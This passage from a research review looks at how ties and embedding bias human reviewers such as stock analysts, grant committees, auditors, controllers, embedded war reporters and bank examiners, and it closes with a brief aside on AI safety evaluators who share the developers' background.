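Michaely and Womack say their data can't decisively separate these explanations, so they described the results to 26 finance professionals and asked which explanation was more convincing. Twenty-three chose conflict of interest over selection, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. Their answers are evidence of what people in the industry believed, and the questionnaire didn't offer emotional attachment as a separate option.

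Investors' reactions are more informative. In the first year after a share sale, a "hold" from the lead bank's analyst lowered the share price by about 2.2 percentage points more than a "hold" from other analysts, while "buy" ratings from the two groups had similar effects. If companies had merely picked the most optimistic analysts, investors should have discounted all of those analysts' ratings. Lin and McNichols infer that the lead banks' analysts were avoiding "sell" ratings to protect the relationship with the client. In *The Integrity of Financial Analysts*, Zhang similarly found that affiliated analysts reacted to unexpectedly good profits much as others did, but were more reluctant to downgrade a company after bad ones.

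Some analysts evidently knew that their published opinions were wrong. NYU Law (2025) summarises the SEC's 2003 complaint against Merrill Lynch, which alleged that the firm's reports on five internet companies conflicted with negative views its analysts had expressed privately. Neither fading attention nor sincere belief can explain why those analysts did not report the problems they had detected.

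Flattering ratings may not have won banks much business, though. In *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates*, Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm examined 16,625 US share and bond offerings from December 1993 to June 2002. After allowing for existing relationships and analysts' career concerns, they found no evidence that aggressive recommendations improved a bank's chance of winning the work, and such recommendations seemed to reduce it. Banks could still have pressed analysts for optimism in the belief that it won business.

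### The reforms of 2000 to 2003

In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure, which bars companies from giving important information to selected analysts or investors before the public has it. The top investment banks reached a $1.4 billion settlement with the SEC and New York's attorney general in 2002 and 2003. Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* lists its main requirements as strict barriers between research and banking staff, funding for independent research, and standard disclosures.

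Research became harder to pay for once analysts could no longer earn a share of banking fees. According to International Business Times, the number of US listed companies with any analyst coverage fell from about 4,400 in 2000 to about 3,600 in 2003, then recovered to 4,285 as independent analysts set up businesses.

The settlement's remaining terms have now ended. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) explains that the banks had argued the restrictions, including a firewall on communication between research and banking departments, were no longer necessary. The SEC consented on 5 December 2025, partly because a 2015 industry rule already covers conflicts between research and banking, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). The court granted Merrill Lynch's request eleven days later.

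The settlement addressed bankers' influence over analysts, but managers of the companies under review could still give or refuse an analyst access, for example by returning calls promptly or not at all.

### Access as reward and punishment

Managers know more about a company than anyone outside it, so an analyst who loses access to them may lose an advantage over rivals. Chen and Matsumoto analysed roughly 20,000 recommendations from 1993 to 2002 and found that companies often gave less information to analysts who rated them unfavourably, according to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006).

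Most of that period came before Regulation Fair Disclosure, but private contact has stayed valuable. In a later survey, *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (Brown, Call and colleagues, 2013), analysts called strong relationships with managers fundamental to their success. Sharp, one of the researchers, had expected the regulation to make private conversations much less useful, but he told IR Impact (*Inside the black box of analyst decision making*, 2014) that managers still appeared to give certain analysts valuable information in private.

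Managers also choose which analysts may ask questions in the conference calls that follow a company's results, and some companies call mainly on analysts who rate them highly. Cohen and Lou found that these companies later had more disappointing profits and more restatements. The practice was also more common at companies that had barely met profit forecasts or were about to issue shares, which suggests that managers favour friendly analysts when they have something to hide. These findings don't show that the analysts had become friendly in order to get called on.

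Analysts can also please managers with a low forecast for the current quarter, because managers like to beat it. Washington University in St. Louis described a study of 8,860 analysts, who cut their current profit forecasts in 19.5% of cases and raised them in 13%. They raised share price targets and forecasts of later profits more often than they cut them (11.2% compared with 9.3%). The researchers think analysts hold back good news from the short-term forecast to suit managers. A researcher who measured only how optimistic the short-term forecasts were would mistake such analysts for strict ones.

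### Favours after bad news

Westphal and Clement (2008), in *Sociopolitical Dynamics in Relations Between Top Managers and Security Analysts*, studied personal favours rather than fees between firms. They surveyed executives and analysts and related the answers to the analysts' ratings. They argue that executives whose companies have released bad news do favours for analysts, who give relatively positive ratings in return.

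In the surveys and interviews, which ran from 2000 to 2004, 63% of analysts said they had received some kind of favour. *To Get Good Research, Phone the Analyst, Don't Read his Reports* (Salmon, 2007) quotes a press report that lists the most common ones. Nearly a third of analysts said an executive had put them in touch with an executive at a rival company. Career advice came next, followed by agreeing to meet the analyst's clients. Some executives also helped analysts get into private clubs.

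Executives did more favours the further profits fell short of expectations. Analysts who had received two favours were half as likely as their colleagues to downgrade the company after poor results. IESE Business School's *Do me a favor* (2009) gives the same figure, but for analysts who had received up to two favours.

Analysts who downgraded a company received fewer favours afterwards and lost personal access to its executives. Westphal and Clement also found evidence that such retaliation deters other analysts from giving negative ratings. Punishing one analyst could therefore make others more lenient, including some whom the executive had never helped.

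Friendship alone doesn't explain why executives did more favours when profits disappointed. But the executives chose whom to help, and they may have picked analysts who already believed in the company and would have kept their ratings anyway. Some favours also give analysts useful information. An analyst who has spoken to a competitor or supplier may have good reason to think that one bad quarter doesn't matter. Stokes, a policy analyst at the CFA Institute's Centre for Financial Market Integrity, made the similar objection that access to suppliers can be a normal part of the working relationship, but that objection doesn't apply to help with a club membership.

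The survey period also spans the reforms, so the figures may overstate how common favours are now. Skolnick, a health-care analyst, told International Business Times that analysts had become much less cozy with managers.

### Delaying bad news about another bank's client

A bank that leads an underwriting deal usually invites other banks to join a syndicate and share the fees. Smaller banks depend on these invitations. Mao and Song (2021), in *Does Reciprocity Affect Analysts' Incentives to Release Timely Information?*, asked whether analysts at these smaller banks repay the lead banks by treating their clients leniently, even though the smaller banks earn no fees from those clients.

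Mao and Song studied companies that shareholders had sued for misleading them, mostly over events in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Each lawsuit specifies when the alleged wrongdoing began and ended, so they could compare how soon analysts downgraded the shares across companies. Analysts at banks that depended on lead banks for invitations to underwriting syndicates delayed releasing bad news. Lead banks retaliated for a time against banks whose analysts did not delay, giving them fewer invitations, according to the Fox School of Business' *How reciprocity lead to conflicts of interest in underwriter syndications*.

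Larger banks that shared the leading role in other deals could repay an invitation with one of their own. In three versions of the analysis, their analysts downgraded the shares earlier than the lead underwriter's own analysts, by about a quarter of the length of the alleged wrongdoing. Analysts at dependent banks were ahead by only about 8% to 15% of that length, which could be due to chance. This suggests that dependence on the lead bank mattered more than working with it repeatedly, since the larger banks did that too. But the direct comparison between the dependent and the larger banks was less conclusive, with p-values from 0.05 to 0.34.

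### Gratitude, access and future business

The company under review paid no fees, but the employers of Mao and Song's analysts stood to lose future invitations, so the analysts may have delayed for business reasons rather than out of a sense of obligation. *Are Analysts' Recommendations for Other Investment Banks Biased?* (Devos, 2014) separates these two motives better. Banks are themselves listed companies, and Devos found that analysts rated other banks more favourably when their own bank belonged to the same syndicates. They also raised their ratings just before the two banks began working together. The analysts had no invitation to be grateful for yet, so hope of future business explains the upgrades better than obligation does.

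The motives of Westphal and Clement's analysts are harder to classify, because an executive who had done them a favour could also do more favours or cut off their access. An analyst who kept a rating might have felt indebted, wanted more help or feared retaliation. To isolate gratitude, researchers would need cases in which the executive had left the company and could no longer reward or punish anyone. Malmendier and Schmidt ruled out future dealings in their laboratory experiment, and gifts still swayed choices, so a sense of obligation could well be part of the analysts' motivation.

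Evidence of what analysts say in private would also help. Salmon suspects that they return favours in published reports, which executives read, and speak more freely to fund managers on the phone. If he is right, the analysts still have their judgment but hide it from the executives who can punish them. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the agents' private estimates were biased too.

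### Years of covering the same company

None of these studies directly tests whether analysts become more lenient, or more accurate, the longer they cover a company. The companies Michaely and Womack studied had been public for a year at most. Lin and McNichols offer an indirect clue because they report average ratings over a longer period, from three years before a share sale to three years after it. Lower numbers are more favourable.

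| Time relative to the share sale | Lead bank's analysts | Unaffiliated analysts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31–36 months before | 2.26 | 2.46 | 0.20 |
| Last six months before | 1.73 | 2.25 | 0.52 |
| First six months after | 1.69 | 2.19 | 0.50 |
| 19–24 months after | 2.16 | 2.27 | 0.11 |
| 31–36 months after | 2.05 | 2.26 | 0.21 |

The gap was widest around the deal and much smaller two years later, when the bank and the company had known each other for longer. If growing familiarity were the cause, the gap would more likely have kept widening. The pattern fits the bank's financial interest better, although it would also appear if companies sold shares through whichever bank's analyst was most enthusiastic at the time. The analysts and companies also changed between periods, so the figures don't follow the same relationships throughout.

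A direct test would have to deal with the selection bias that affects research on auditors, because analysts tend to cover companies they like and avoid the rest. Changes of employer might help, since they may have little to do with the company under review. In the year after a share sale, about 8% of the ratings that Lin and McNichols tracked ended because the analyst left their employer.

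## Reviewers who share a school or a research field with those they judge

Reviewers can share a school or research field with the people they judge before any working relationship begins, so researchers can use these ties to study closeness separately from its length. For example, a stock analyst and a finance chief may have attended the same university without meeting, and two scientists may know each other only through their papers. But a reviewer with a shared background often also knows more about the work, so it is hard to tell whether a better verdict reflects that knowledge or favouritism.

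### Separating expertise from bias in grant review

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, committees of working scientists score grant applications, and those scores largely determine who gets funded. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017) found that these reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. An earlier draft (Li 2013) explains the method in more detail.

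Li obtained records of 93,558 applications for the NIH's main research grant between 1992 and 2005, along with attendance lists for the committee meetings. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. The NIH bars applicants' co-authors, advisers and departmental colleagues from taking part in the review, so this measure mostly captures a shared research field rather than friendship.

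Li compared applicants cited by permanent committee members with applicants cited by temporary ones. Comparing applicants who had such ties with those who didn't would be misleading, because good scientists attract more citations from everyone, including reviewers. Permanent members serve four-year terms, write the first assessment of eight to ten applications per meeting and attend every discussion. Temporary members assess one or two applications and often miss the votes on the rest. The two groups have very similar publication records, and many scientists serve in both roles at different times. The applicants each group cites are therefore probably equally good on average, but those cited by permanent members have a tie to a more influential reviewer.

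Li also needed to know how good each application was, including those that the NIH rejected. Applicants for this grant usually have much of the research under way, and they often publish it even if they don't get the money. She searched for articles by the applicant that matched the proposal's title and appeared within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted how often other scientists cited them. As a check, she compared applications with the same score, only some of which were funded because some NIH institutes had more money than others. The funded ones did not earn more citations, so winning a grant did not seem to inflate the measure.

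### Why a biased expert can still be useful

In Li's model, a reviewer advises a committee on whether to fund a proposal. An unbiased reviewer recommends it if its expected quality exceeds U, the value of spending the money elsewhere. A reviewer who favours the field by an amount B lowers this threshold to U − B.

Suppose that U is 70 and B is 5 (invented figures). The biased expert will support some undeserving proposals worth between 65 and 70. An unbiased outsider whose estimates are often wrong by 15 points could do more damage by supporting proposals worth 60 and rejecting ones worth 80. The committee should therefore follow the expert's advice while B is small and ignore it once B is large enough.

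Bias and expertise should leave different patterns in the records. In simplified form, Li estimated

chance of funding = baseline + b × P + (q + e × R) × quality + other factors,

where P is the number of permanent members who had cited the applicant, and R is 1 if there was at least one and 0 otherwise. The other factors include the total number of committee members who had cited the applicant. If b is positive, a permanent member's tie helps an applicant however good or bad the work is, which Li interprets as bias. If e is positive, the committee distinguishes good work from bad more sharply when a permanent member knows the field, which she interprets as expertise.

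### How large the two effects were

On average, 21.4% of applications scored well enough to win funding. Before any adjustment, that chance was 3.3 percentage points higher for each permanent member who had cited the applicant. The figure fell to 1.5 points after Li allowed for applicants' past publications and grants, and to 0.7 points when she compared applicants with the same total number of ties. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from differences between the applicants.

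With quality controlled for, the estimated bias was 0.5 points for each permanent member tied to the applicant, roughly what an applicant would gain from work that earned 73 more citations. The estimated effect of expertise was also substantial. Every 100 future citations raised the chance of funding by 0.67 points for applicants with a tie to a temporary member and 1.09 points for those with a tie to a permanent one. In the published version, which measures quality more narrowly, bias was 0.7 points and committees were more than twice as responsive to quality when a permanent member had a tie.

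These estimates assume that funding rises with quality in a straight line. The published version also divides the applications into quarters by quality, which avoids that assumption. The first comparison in the table is between applicants with the same number of ties, as before. The second compares the same applicant across meetings and counts ties to members of either kind.

| Quality of the application | Effect of a tie to a permanent instead of a temporary member | Effect of one more tie, same applicant over time |
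|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −0.2 points | +0.4 points |
| Second quarter | +0.2 points | +0.9 points |
| Third quarter | +0.4 points | +1.1 points |
| Highest quarter | +1.9 points | +0.9 points |

In the first comparison, only the best applications clearly benefited. Bias should have helped the weakest ones too, but better information should have hurt them, so the two effects may have cancelled out. In the second comparison, even the weakest applications gained, which is hard to explain without bias. But a scientist's work may improve over the same period that more reviewers come to cite it, and following one applicant over time doesn't rule this out. The estimate of bias therefore depends on which comparison one trusts, although weak applications gained less than strong ones in both.

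To weigh bias against expertise, Li calculated which applications would have won funding if committees had treated applicants with ties to permanent members as if they had none. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have earned 2% to 3% fewer citations. On balance, reviewers with ties to applicants slightly improved the choice of projects.

Differences between committees were much larger. At a typical committee, a one standard deviation increase in an application's quality raised its chance of funding by 6.3%, compared with 13.3% at a committee better than three quarters of the others. At a quarter or more of the committees, better applications were less likely to be funded. As with restaurant inspectors and bank examiners, who the reviewers were mattered more than how close they were to the people they reviewed.

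Citations are an imperfect test of whether a committee chose well, because they reflect the preferences of the wider scientific community. If that community overrates established scientists, a committee that does the same will appear to have good judgment. Bias may also do harm that citations to existing projects don't measure. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded* (2017), Li warned that a field that looks like a closed club may deter students from entering it. She also told Kellogg Insight, in *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), that the balance could be different in financial regulation, where the harm from bias may well outweigh the benefits of expertise.

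### Experts who give lower scores

Reviewers aren't always more generous to people in their own field. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition at an American medical school for research on hormone-related diseases. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 senior and junior researchers, who scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. This produced 2,130 scores.

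To measure closeness, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian describe each proposal with standard medical keywords, then compared these with the keywords on the evaluator's own papers. They treated the two sets of keywords as vectors, used the angle between them as the distance, and ranked all the evaluator-proposal pairs from closest to most distant. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so closer evaluators did not receive worse ones.

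The closest evaluators scored proposals about 0.9 points lower than the most distant ones did (plausibly 0.2 to 1.5 points), after adjusting for each evaluator's general strictness. The effect is fairly large, since scores typically varied by 1.7 points after allowing for the proposal and the evaluator. Ranking the proposals by their closest evaluators' scores instead of everyone's would have moved the average proposal by about 32 places out of 150.

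Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more in a proposal, especially its flaws. Outsiders can often see the promise of an idea, but it takes experience to know that a particular method will probably fail. In DeAngelo's formula, closeness would then make reviewers more likely to detect flaws without making them less likely to report them.

Rivalry might also explain the harsher scores, since a scientist might mark down a proposal that competes with their own research. Boudreau and colleagues argue against this because scores fell steadily with closeness and did not drop suddenly among the closest pairs, where rivalry should be strongest. They also found no sign that the effect depended on the evaluator's seniority or the proposal's novelty, but those last tests used only 689 of the scores and could have missed sizeable differences. They didn't track how the research turned out,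 so the experiment can't show whether the harsher scores were more accurate.

Two differences between the studies may reconcile this result with the favouritism at the NIH. NIH reviewers know whose proposal they are reading and can argue for it in a meeting, while the evaluators in the experiment worked alone and did not know the applicants' names. Boudreau and colleagues also give this as a reason the two are hard to compare. The studies also measured closeness differently, Li by citations and the experiment by shared keywords. Scientists tend to cite work they find useful, so Li's close reviewers had in a sense already approved of the applicant, whereas two people can share all their keywords and think poorly of each other's research. Knowing a subject probably makes reviewers stricter, and any leniency probably comes from their opinion of the applicant or a wish to promote the applicant's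 line of work.

Published reviews of finished papers provide some support for this. The journal PLOS ONE asks reviewers to judge only a study's scientific validity, not its importance. Across 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts, reviewers still gave higher scores to authors who were closer to them in the co-authorship network. Scores rose by about 0.11 points on a four-point scale for each step closer, so a reviewer three steps closer would score a paper about a third of a point higher.

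A step in this network is closer to acquaintance than a shared keyword is, but it isn't purely personal. Scientists with the same collaborators often learned the same methods, and may sincerely disagree with outsiders about what counts as sound evidence. If that is the cause, a rule against reviewing one's friends would remove little of the bias. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) notes that researchers had reported little about how reviewers reach their decisions. Scores alone don't show whether a favorable review came from loyalty or from a shared scientific outlook.

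### Analysts who attended the same university as an executive

Share prices offer a clearer test of whether a tie gives a reviewer information. In *Sell Side School Ties*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2008) collected the educational backgrounds of stock analysts and of the senior officers and directors of the American companies those analysts rated between 1993 and 2006. They counted a tie when an analyst had attended the same institution as one of a company's senior officers or directors.

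They then compared analysts' "buy" recommendations at companies where the analysts had a tie with the same analysts' "buy" recommendations elsewhere. Shares in the first group returned 5.4 percentage points more per year. Because the same analysts made both sets of recommendations, the gap can't be explained by well-educated analysts being better at the job. Michaely and Womack found the reverse for analysts whose bank had arranged a company's share sale. Those analysts' "buy" ratings did worse than other analysts' ratings.

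A shared university could help analysts because executives may pass useful news to fellow graduates, or because analysts may be better judges of people from a familiar background. Regulation Fair Disclosure, the 2000 rule against giving important information to selected analysts, should have ended the first advantage but not the second.

| Period | Extra return on "buy" ratings with a school tie |
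|---|---|
| Before the rule | 8.16 percentage points a year |
| After the rule | 0.14 percentage points a month, indistinguishable from zero |

The advantage therefore seems to have come from private information. Other things changed for American analysts at about the same time, including the collapse of technology shares and the reforms to research at investment banks. But the disclosure rule is the most likely reason for the American decline, because the UK had no comparable rule change and the advantage of a school tie there was large both before and after 2000.

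These results count against the idea that a shared school made analysts too generous. If analysts had recommended companies out of loyalty, their "buy" ratings should have performed worse than usual, at least once private information stopped flowing. There was no clear sign of this, although the later figures are compatible with a loss of up to about 2 percentage points a year.

Loyalty may also have kept analysts from issuing downgrades. Cohen and colleagues found that ties gave analysts no advantage in "sell" recommendations. They suggest that executives shared only good news, or that analysts also heard bad news but tacitly agreed not to act on it. In the second case, analysts would have known of problems and kept quiet, much like those who avoided downgrades after receiving favours from executives. Returns on published ratings can't capture such withheld downgrades.

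These analysts' clients gained at other investors' expense. The regulator wanted to end an advantage that came from access rather than skill. A tie can thus make a reviewer more accurate while making the process less fair, and in a study that measures only accuracy, the tie will look like a benefit.

### Former partners who oversee their old firm

Auditors have access to a company's books, so a shared background with its managers probably gives them less new information than it would give an analyst. It can still make an auditor more trusting, as in the experiment where audit managers were more willing to agree with a finance chief who was a former colleague. Former audit partners can also join the board's audit committee, which hires, oversees and can dismiss the auditor.

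Christensen, Omer and colleagues (2019), in *Affiliated Former Partners on the Audit Committee*, studied clients of the four largest accounting firms between 2004 and 2012. Some of these clients had a former partner of their current audit firm on their audit committee. Social identity theory predicts that these former partners will be sympathetic to the firm they are reviewing, because they spent much of their career there.

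Companies with such a member were less likely to dismiss the firm in the following year, as the theory predicts. But their accounts were also less likely to need restating later, and their auditors were better at reporting weak internal controls in time. The companies also paid 3% less in audit fees on average and received their audit reports sooner. Former partners therefore do not seem to have protected poor work or steered extra money to their old firm.

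Christensen and colleagues think these members knew how the firm worked and could communicate with it more easily. The results could also reflect selection, because a company that cares about good accounts may be more likely to recruit an experienced auditor to its board. Christensen and colleagues weighted the comparison companies to make the two groups similar on measured characteristics, but this can't remove unmeasured differences. Someone with the same experience from a rival audit firm might have done just as well.

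Earlier studies by Menon and Williams and by Lennox linked former audit partners in management to worse audits. The finance chief prepares the accounts and may want the auditor to accept an aggressive figure, so a finance chief who is a former colleague could exploit the auditor's trust. An audit committee member, by contrast, is supposed to share the auditor's aim of getting the figures right. Christensen and colleagues add that more recent research found less reason for concern about former partners in management after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

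### Ties that carry little useful information

In *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science*, Fisman, Shi and colleagues found that candidates for China's national academies of sciences and engineering were 39% more likely to be elected if they came from the same home town as a member of the selection committee. Sharing a home town gives a reviewer no information about a candidate's work. All of the advantage arose at the stage where the committee meets in person.

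Elected candidates with a home-town tie were half as likely as the others elected to have published a high-impact paper. If the committee had favoured connected candidates because it had better information about them, those it elected would have been at least as good as the others. Publications aren't the only reason to elect someone, but a gap that large is difficult to attribute to expertise. The favouritism also had wider consequences, because membership raises a scientist's chance of leading a university and goes with about $9.5 million more in annual funding for the member's institution.

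Fisman and colleagues describe home-town ties as a common basis for exchanging favours in China, so the cause could be reciprocity or the expectation of a favour in return as much as group loyalty. The importance of the meeting is consistent with all three explanations, since a committee member can speak up for a candidate there and colleagues can see who did.

An audience affects some ties differently from others. Ferriani, Cattani and colleagues (2020) examined eight years of a Norwegian advertising award in *The interplay between status and social proximity in peer evaluations*. They found that a nominee's status and connections to the jury could help or hurt, depending on whether the jury judged in public or in private.

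A shared background is thus most useful when it helps the reviewer understand the work, as a common research field does, and when the other person has no interest in a lenient verdict. It is most dangerous when it creates an obligation without adding knowledge. Many reviewers have both kinds of tie. Like the experts in the grant competition, an AI safety evaluator with the same technical training as the developers may spot flaws that an outsider would miss. But the competition hid the experts' and applicants' names from each other, so an expert could mark down a colleague's proposal without either of them knowing it. An evaluator who works beside the developers knows whose work is being judged, and the developers know who is judging it.

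## Studies of people placed inside the group they watch or check

Large companies, the US military and government regulators have all placed people inside the groups those people were meant to watch or check. Most of the evidence on the effects comes from surveys, comparisons of published articles, and official reports, so it is easier to establish that embedded people differed from others than why.

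### Controllers who answer to two managers

A business-unit controller is the finance specialist in one division of a company. The controller helps the division's manager make decisions but must also report honestly to headquarters on how the division is doing, and the manager's bonus may depend on that report.

Eskenazi, Hartmann and Rietdijk, in *Why Controllers Compromise on their Fiduciary Duties*, describe four ways to design a controller's job, drawn from earlier work by Sathe. An "involved" controller puts the division first, and an "independent" one puts headquarters first. A company can also split the duties between two people, or look for a "strong" controller who does both well. Controllers who take part in a division's decisions usually get better information about it, and get it sooner, so separating the duties may be less safe than it sounds.

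Putting more emphasis on controllers' duty to headquarters, to counter a lean toward the division, may backfire. Maas and Matějka (2009) surveyed 134 controllers for *Balancing the dual responsibilities of business unit controllers*. Those whose jobs put more emphasis on this duty had more role conflict (people expected incompatible things of them) and more role ambiguity (they were less sure what the job required). Both were associated with more misreporting of the division's data.

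Designers expect a stronger tie to headquarters to make a controller more willing to report problems, but the controller still works in the division every day and has to help its manager. Approving a doubtful figure is one way to relieve the strain of serving both sides. The manager may also confide less in a controller who seems to be headquarters' agent, and the controller would then detect fewer problems to report.

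The survey doesn't establish that the emphasis on headquarters caused the misreporting. Headquarters may stress that duty most in divisions whose figures it already distrusts, and controllers who put up with misreporting may feel more conflict as a result. The duty could also discourage misreporting in ways unrelated to role conflict, so these links don't show its overall effect. The survey also doesn't suggest that companies should emphasise the division instead. According to Eskenazi and colleagues, it linked more emphasis on local duties to more slack, which includes padding a budget so that its targets are easy to meet.

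### Social pressure and sympathy for the manager

Hartmann (2014), in *Finance*, describes an experiment on how controllers respond to pressure, and the description matches an experiment he published with Maas in 2010. Controllers read about an ice cream and soft drinks business whose manager and controller both think it can earn a 13.5% return next year. The manager wants a budget based on 11%, partly so that the managers don't miss their bonuses again, and headquarters is very unlikely to find out. Hartmann and Maas varied how much the controller took part in strategic decisions and how hard the manager pushed, then asked how likely the controller in the story was to go along with the request.

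Participants thought the controller was more likely to give in when he was more involved in strategy and under more pressure. Their own scores for Machiavellianism, a manipulative and self-serving personality trait, also helped to predict their answers. Eskenazi and colleagues summarise the 2010 result more narrowly, saying that highly Machiavellian controllers were likely to pad the budget when their jobs emphasised local duties and the manager pressed them. Such controllers would probably comply because the manager is powerful, which looks more like self-interest than affection.

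Eskenazi and colleagues looked for signs of sympathy in controllers' brain activity. They recruited 29 controllers in the Netherlands, who had nearly nine years' experience on average, and gave them six scenarios in which a manager asks the controller to break the rules. In three, the manager has a personal stake, such as a bonus he is counting on while his family is in difficulty. In the other three, he wants to help the company, for instance by saving a valuable project.

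One to five weeks later, the controllers watched clips of emotional faces and moving shapes while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. A rhythm in the brain's movement areas weakens when people move or watch someone else move. Eskenazi and colleagues treated a larger drop in this rhythm during the face clips as a sign that someone automatically mirrors other people's emotions.

Controllers with a larger drop said they were more likely to give in, but the link was clear only when the manager had a personal stake, as in the bonus scenario, where the correlation was 0.41. Controllers who merely feared the manager should have given in just as readily when the manager wanted to help the company, so sympathy is the more natural explanation.

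The finding is uncertain, however. With 29 people, the true correlation for the bonus scenario could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.7. The drop in the rhythm also may not measure sympathy very well, because it was only weakly related to the controllers' answers on an empathy questionnaire, and those links could be due to chance. The managers were imaginary, so the study shows at most that some people are more easily swayed than others. It did not test whether a controller becomes easier to sway after years with the same manager.

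### Reporters who travelled with the troops

About 600 journalists joined American and allied military units for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. They ate, slept and travelled with the soldiers, and depended on them for protection. Other reporters worked from Baghdad or moved around independently. Like reviewers, reporters are supposed to tell outsiders what they find, although they don't approve or reject anything. Researchers can compare what the two groups published.

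In *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units*, Pfau, Haigh and colleagues analysed 291 articles in four large American newspapers from the first five days of ground operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and the 1991 Gulf War. Coders rated each article's tone toward the military from 1 to 7, with higher numbers more favourable. Articles by embedded reporters averaged 4.27 and those by other reporters 3.42, a difference of about one standard deviation. The paper presents this as a comparison within the Iraq war, but the article counts in its tables show that the averages pool all three wars. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences between the wars.

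A later paper, *A Comparison of Embedded and Nonembedded Print Coverage of the U.S. Invasion* (Haigh, Pfau and colleagues, 2006), avoids this problem by using only articles about Iraq. It compares 50 articles by embedded reporters with 375 by others, from the first three weeks of the invasion and three weeks in November 2004.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Embedded | Not embedded |
|---|---|---|
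| Favourable tone toward the military | 4.48 | 4.13 |
| Trust in the soldiers | 4.68 | 4.15 |
| Authoritativeness of the article | 5.24 | 4.76 |

The gap is about 0.5 standard deviations in tone and about 0.8 in trust. The middle of the scale is 4, so even the embedded reporters' articles were only mildly favourable on average.

The coders in both studies were Department of Defense public affairs staff. Pfau and colleagues argue that any pro-military bias would have affected both groups of articles. But the coders also had to work out from each article whether its author was embedded, and they may have rated embedded authors more generously for having shared the soldiers' hardships.

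If sympathy caused the difference in tone, it developed quickly, since the earlier study covered only the first days of fighting. Both papers suggest that danger speeds up the growth of trust. Haigh and colleagues found that the difference in tone did not change significantly between the invasion and November 2004, but this doesn't show how a longer stay affects a reporter. The number of embedded reporters fell from about 700 to 23 after the invasion and then rose to 96, so many of the later ones had probably not been there throughout.

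### What embedded reporters could see

Embedded reporters may have written more favourably about the military because of what they could see rather than how they felt. In *Controlling the Media in Iraq*, published in *Contexts*, the sociologist Andrew Lindner describes a study of 742 articles by 156 reporters from the first six weeks of the war. He compared the subjects the articles covered and the people they quoted instead of rating the articles' tone.

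Embedded reporters used a soldier as a source in 93% of their articles, more than twice as often as independent reporters did. Independent reporters used an Iraqi source in nearly three quarters of theirs. About half of the embedded reporters' articles covered combat or troop movements, and independent reporters covered the fighting almost as often. But only 12% of embedded reporters' articles mentioned civilian deaths, compared with 30% of articles by independent reporters and half of those by reporters in Baghdad.

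Lindner attributes the difference mainly to access. Embedded reporters had to stay with their units, so they could not easily interview local civilians. Reporters in Baghdad wrote a lot about civilians and less about soldiers, which fits this explanation. An embedded reviewer could likewise know a team well but seldom meet the people its work affects, and being less fond of the team would not fix that.

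Embedded reporters had also agreed that military officials could review their reports before release and remove reporters from the programme at any time. Some may have held back criticism to keep their places, much as analysts avoid annoying managers who control their access. News organisations and reporters also chose whether to take part, and those who admired the military may have been more eager to join.

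Content analysis can show that two sets of articles differ, but not which of these causes was responsible. Without an independent record of events, it also can't show which articles were more accurate, since a favourable article may be fair if the soldiers behaved well. The choice of subjects reveals more than the tone, because at least 2,100 civilians died in the first six weeks, whatever a reporter thought of the army.

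### The New York Fed's examiners inside the banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central banking system, supervises several of the country's largest banks. It has kept teams of examiners at those banks, where they could attend meetings and question managers throughout the year. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent the crisis.

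Beim interviewed about two dozen employees for his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009). He described an organisation that deferred too much to the banks and discouraged its staff from speaking up. Supervisors sought consensus, which tended to weaken or delay their conclusions. One employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks on the job.

A newcomer can learn within three weeks which opinions colleagues welcome, but the trust that rotation rules are meant to interrupt takes longer to grow. Much of what Beim described was pressure within the Fed, and examiners who replaced their colleagues at a bank would have faced it too.

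The second account comes from Carmen Segarra, a lawyer whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 to examine the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The Fed dismissed her after about seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. The news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in 2014.

In one recording, the Fed's senior official at Goldman described a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as legal but shady. After the examiners questioned Goldman about the deal, one of them suggested reassuring Goldman that the questions were not necessarily a criticism, so that it would keep telling them about such deals. Segarra also said that her superiors pressed her to change her conclusion that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest.

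The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra solely for her performance. She sued, claiming that the Fed had punished her for her findings about Goldman. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2014, ruling that the law she relied on did not cover her complaint, without settling whether her criticism of Goldman was right. The dispute over Goldman's policy may also have been an honest disagreement, since an examiner could reasonably think the bank had a policy but a poor one.

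The recordings show how examiners talk after they notice a problem, which published ratings and violation counts leave out. These examiners were still paying attention, but they softened their approach at least partly to keep information coming, a motive that requires no affection for the bank. An embedded reviewer who needs voluntary disclosures has this motive from the first day, so a replacement would have it too.

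But Segarra chose which meetings to record, and journalists chose which excerpts to publish, so her case shows that such conversations took place but doesn't show how common they were. She was also newer than many of her colleagues and more willing to confront people, so her disagreement with them can't show how years at a bank affect an examiner. Beim's interviews cover more people, but he was asking why supervision had failed, and staff looking back on a crisis may remember deference better than objections. Similar doubts apply to the FDIC examiners' accounts of managers who deleted their findings.

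### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

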